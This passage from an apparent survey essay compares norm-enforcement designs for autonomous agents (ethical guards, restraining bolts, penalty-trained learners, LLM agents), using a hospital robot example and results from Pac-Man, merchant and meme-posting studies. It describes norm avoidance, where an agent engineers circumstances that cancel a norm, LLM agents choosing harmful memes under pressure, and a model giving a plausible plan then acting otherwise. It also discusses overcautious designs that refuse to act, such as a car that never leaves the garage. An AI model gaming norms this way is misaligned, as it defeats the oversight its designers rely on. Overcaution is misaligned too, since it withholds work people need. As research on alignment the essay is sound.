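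Other designs put norms in a separate component. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces this idea to Arkin's ethical governor, which restricts a weapon system to actions that the laws of war allow, and to a robot by Winfield and colleagues that simulates the results of possible actions and filters out unacceptable ones. Dennis and colleagues later developed ways to verify such decisions formally. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) uses three modules. One reasons about which types of action are morally permitted, another picks the most useful permitted action, and a guard blocks actions that are not permitted.

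Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, express this division as a formula. Norms set limits, and values rank the options within them:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

In each situation, the agent takes the highest-value action in the acceptable region. The designer has to decide whether that region includes actions that no norm mentions. Under a permissive default, the agent may do anything that no norm forbids, while under a restrictive default it may do only what a norm explicitly permits or requires.

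A BDI plan library works much like a restrictive default, so in an unforeseen case the agent is likely to do too little. A language model behind a guard works like a permissive default and may do something that nobody thought to forbid. Sileno and Zurek warn that norms can be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date, and can rule out valuable behaviour, so someone has to keep reviewing them.

An agent also has to recognise when a norm is relevant. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a vehicle can appear to make an ethical choice without having recognised that it faced one. If the robot's map doesn't mark the children's ward, the robot may still avoid the ward every night, but only because another route is shorter.

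### From a written norm to a penalty

Symbolic norms can also constrain a reinforcement learner. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, borrowed the name of their method from science fiction. A restraining bolt gives the learner extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a formula in temporal logic. But rewarding compliance can encourage the same stalling as in the corridor example, because the agent may prolong its run to keep collecting rewards. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, therefore penalise violations. For the children's ward, their method would work like this:

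1. The designer writes down what counts as a violation, here $\Diamond(\text{night} \wedge \text{childrens\_ward})$, meaning that at some moment it is night and the robot is in the ward.
2. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that follows the robot's history and signals each violation.
3. The automaton's state becomes part of the learner's state. This matters for norms with deadlines, because whether the robot has broken them depends on what it did earlier.
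4. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that make the best policy respect the ranking.
5. The robot learns from its usual reward R minus the penalty rᵢ for each norm i that it violates:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{i} r_i\, \mathbb{1}[\text{norm } i \text{ violated}]$$

In step 4, a more important norm can have a smaller penalty. Suppose each move takes 1 off the robot's total, and the route through the children's ward saves six moves. To keep the robot out when there is plenty of time, the penalty for entering the ward must be more than 6, say 7. The hospital ranks another norm higher, that urgent samples must arrive within half an hour. If only the short route is fast enough, taking it changes the robot's total by 6 − 7 = −1 compared with the long route, before counting any penalty for lateness. A lateness penalty of 2 is then enough to send the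 robot through the ward, so anyone who reads only the penalties will get the hospital's priorities backwards.

The same thing happened in a test by Neufeld and colleagues, in which a simulated merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. Reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding dangerous areas, but the calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and stayed out of another, even though the route through that second area had more to collect. When its only norm was to avoid dangerous areas, it had circled near its home until time ran out.

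Neufeld and colleagues prove that the best policy under these penalties minimises violations in order of rank, with later violations counting for less. The calculation took about two and a half hours for two norms on this small map.

The method also makes a trained policy easier to correct. In Jason-RL, deleting a penalty has no effect on a robot that has finished training. This method keeps separate value estimates for each norm, so people can suspend a norm after training, although they may need to recalculate the penalties. In a demonstration, the merchant was forbidden to cut wood. After 15 steps, it was permitted to cut wood when it carried none, so it cut one load and then obeyed the ban again.

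### Testing the norms in Pac-Man

The merchant's learner stored its values in a table, which is impractical for larger problems. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, used neural networks instead and searched for suitable penalties by trial and error. They tested the method in a version of the video game Pac-Man with two ghosts. Eating a ghost is worth 200 points, so a learner rewarded only for its score will eat as many as it can. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. The results table compares two standard learning methods, DQN and PPO, using averages from 20 separately trained policies that each played 10,000 games.

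| Learner | Norm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| DQN | Vegan | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| PPO | None | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| PPO | Vegan | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |

The norm almost eliminated ghost-eating. DQN's score fell by about 620 points per game, less than the roughly 740 it had earned from ghosts without the norm, so the lower scores don't mean that the agents played badly.

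Conflicting norms were harder to follow. Neufeld and colleagues added a higher-ranked norm that required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. PPO broke this norm in fewer than 4 per cent of games and ate about one ghost per game, close to the minimum. DQN broke it in 41 per cent of games and won 18 per cent. When the agents had to learn from images of the game instead of a prepared description, training on the conflicting norms failed. Agents given the same written norms thus followed them more or less reliably depending on the learning method and its inputs.

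A strict ranking of norms can also be a mistake. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose top-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some risk, the car stays in the garage. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight decline on a higher one. This is more sensible, but the designer has to choose how far to relax the ranking, and people can no longer predict the outcome from the order of the norms alone.

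Violation counts can also miss unwanted behaviour. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses symbolic advisers representing different stakeholders to work out whether a norm applies in a given situation, while a reinforcement learner chooses the actions. Alcaraz identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which the agent gets around the norms, for instance by creating the circumstances that cancel one. If the hospital allows the robot into the children's ward when its battery is nearly empty, the robot might learn to run its battery down. It would never break the norm as written, so its violation count would stay at zero.

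### Mental concepts as a layer over any technology

People usually think about agents in terms of goals, plans and beliefs, whatever technology the agents use. In *The Cognitive Hourglass*, Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) want engineers to keep these concepts as a layer between people and that technology. They compare this layer to the Internet Protocol, the narrow neck of an hourglass between many applications above and many kinds of network below. It would carry wishes, plans, constraints, explanations and beliefs. For example, a nurse could state a wish and a constraint and receive a plan with reasons, whether a Jason program, a trained policy or a language model produced it.

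Ricci and colleagues warn against "eliminativism", the view that engineers can discard higher-level concepts once they understand the mechanisms underneath. They point out that chemists can explain bonds in terms of physics without giving up the laws of bonding. Agiollo and Omicini agree, but concede that doing without these concepts may be easier and faster, and may do no harm in simple systems with few agents.

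Ricci and colleagues leave open what the neck should contain and how to build it. For alignment, the crucial part is the connection between the wish and the mechanism that acts on it. A language model could give the nurse a suitable plan and a convincing reason, then do something else. The layer would make the agent easier to talk to but would not by itself satisfy the second premise of the argument from explicit goals.

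Dignum and Dignum propose that designers start with a traditional agent and use language models for particular parts, such as the practical details of a complex action. The traditional agent would then check that the action had the expected result. They also want agents to have explicit norms, roles and communication protocols, because many risks arise when several agents act together.

They acknowledge that traditional agents are limited because people have to supply all the agents' knowledge by hand. But they consider a bad action worse than no action. An agent that can't act will ask its user, whereas other agents may build on a bad action before anyone notices, and someone then has to undo all of it. This argument is persuasive for booking flights, but less so for delivering an urgent blood sample at three in the morning, when waiting for an answer may do as much harm as choosing a poor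 route.

### The case against hand-built structure

The alternative is to train a capable model on examples of good conduct and give it instructions in ordinary language. The case for this can draw on weaknesses that supporters of explicit structure themselves acknowledge:

1. Alignment matters most in cases nobody foresaw.
2. Hand-written goals and norms are reliable only in cases that somebody foresaw.
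3. A capable model has learned a great deal about what people usually want, so it can apply an instruction sensibly to a new case.
4. Models keep improving, whereas a hand-written norm improves only when someone rewrites it.
5. A readable goal can also give false assurance, because reviewers may trust it when something else governs the agent.

The second step is well supported. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes how the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s failed on questions their rules didn't cover, and how the difficulty of turning experts' knowledge into rules held the approach back. The car that never leaves the garage and the robot that neglects the urgent sample both follow their written priorities exactly. A model that understood what a car or a hospital is for would probably avoid both mistakes.

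The third step is more doubtful, because a model can identify what people want without acting on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that language models can do well on tests of moral dilemmas but behave destructively as agents with conflicting goals. The *MemeEconomy* results fit this pattern, since the models recognised most of the harmful memes when they had nothing at stake.

Those results give mixed evidence on the fourth step. Sakib and colleagues found that pressure had some of its largest effects on the most capable models. But without pressure, GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models chose harmful memes in 26 to 39 per cent of rounds, compared with 72 to 79 per cent for two smaller Gemma models. The Gemma models were still the worst under pressure.

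Two other replies come from researchers who build agent systems. Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues argue in *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* that more powerful models do not by themselves solve old engineering problems and may amplify them. Their roadmap collects the opinions of people who chose to attend a workshop. In the slides for *30 Years of Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2025) considers language models a poor choice for autonomous agents and sees a role for hybrids, partly because the models plan badly. The slides' evidence on planning is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

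None of these replies shows that a BDI program would have prevented the failures. Suppose a BDI agent with the goal of earning karma used one of the same language models to choose its memes. It would post the same harmful memes unless someone had written a norm against them and the agent could recognise when a meme broke it. That recognition takes another learned model. Sakib and colleagues trained a small one on their logs. It decided correctly whether to block a choice 97.5 per cent of the time on their own data, but only 78 per cent of the time on an outside collection of hateful memes. With an explicit norm, the agent applies that model's judgement at a fixed point, and the model choosing the memes cannot overrule the decision.

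The objection about false assurance is strongest when a language model or trained policy can ignore the written goal. It is weaker when an interpreter must act on the goal, because a reviewer can change the goal and check that the behaviour changes. This test shows only that the goal has an effect, so the staff and patients still have to judge whether it is the right goal.

### Comparisons on the same task

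Much of this literature is argument. Ricci and colleagues, Dignum and Dignum, Sileno and Zurek, and Winikoff report no experiments on alignment. Most of the studies that measure behaviour don't include BDI programs. The Pac-Man experiment compares a trained policy with and without symbolic norms, and *MemeEconomy* compares language models with and without pressure.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) comes closer to comparing designs. It counts ethical violations by LLM agents and by reinforcement learners, some of which had their policies adjusted after training. Among the LLM agents, the one without ethical guidance scored the most points and committed the most violations. A guiding statement in the prompt reduced violations. But the language model was Llama 2 7B, which is small and several generations old, and none of the agents had a BDI program.

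The airline test of Soteria by He and colleagues is better evidence that explicit rules can improve compliance, because it used a newer model. But it also did not use a BDI program, and it measured compliance with written rules, which may not capture everything the airline's customers want.

None of these studies compares the alignment of a BDI hybrid with that of a plain LLM agent or a trained policy on the same task. A fair test would give the hybrid and the LLM agent the same language model, tools and instructions, and train the policy in the same simulated hospital. It should include requests whose literal meaning differs from what the person wants, and situations that no written norm covers. Ward staff who had no part in writing the norms should judge the results, because a count of violations would miss any harms the designers did not think of.
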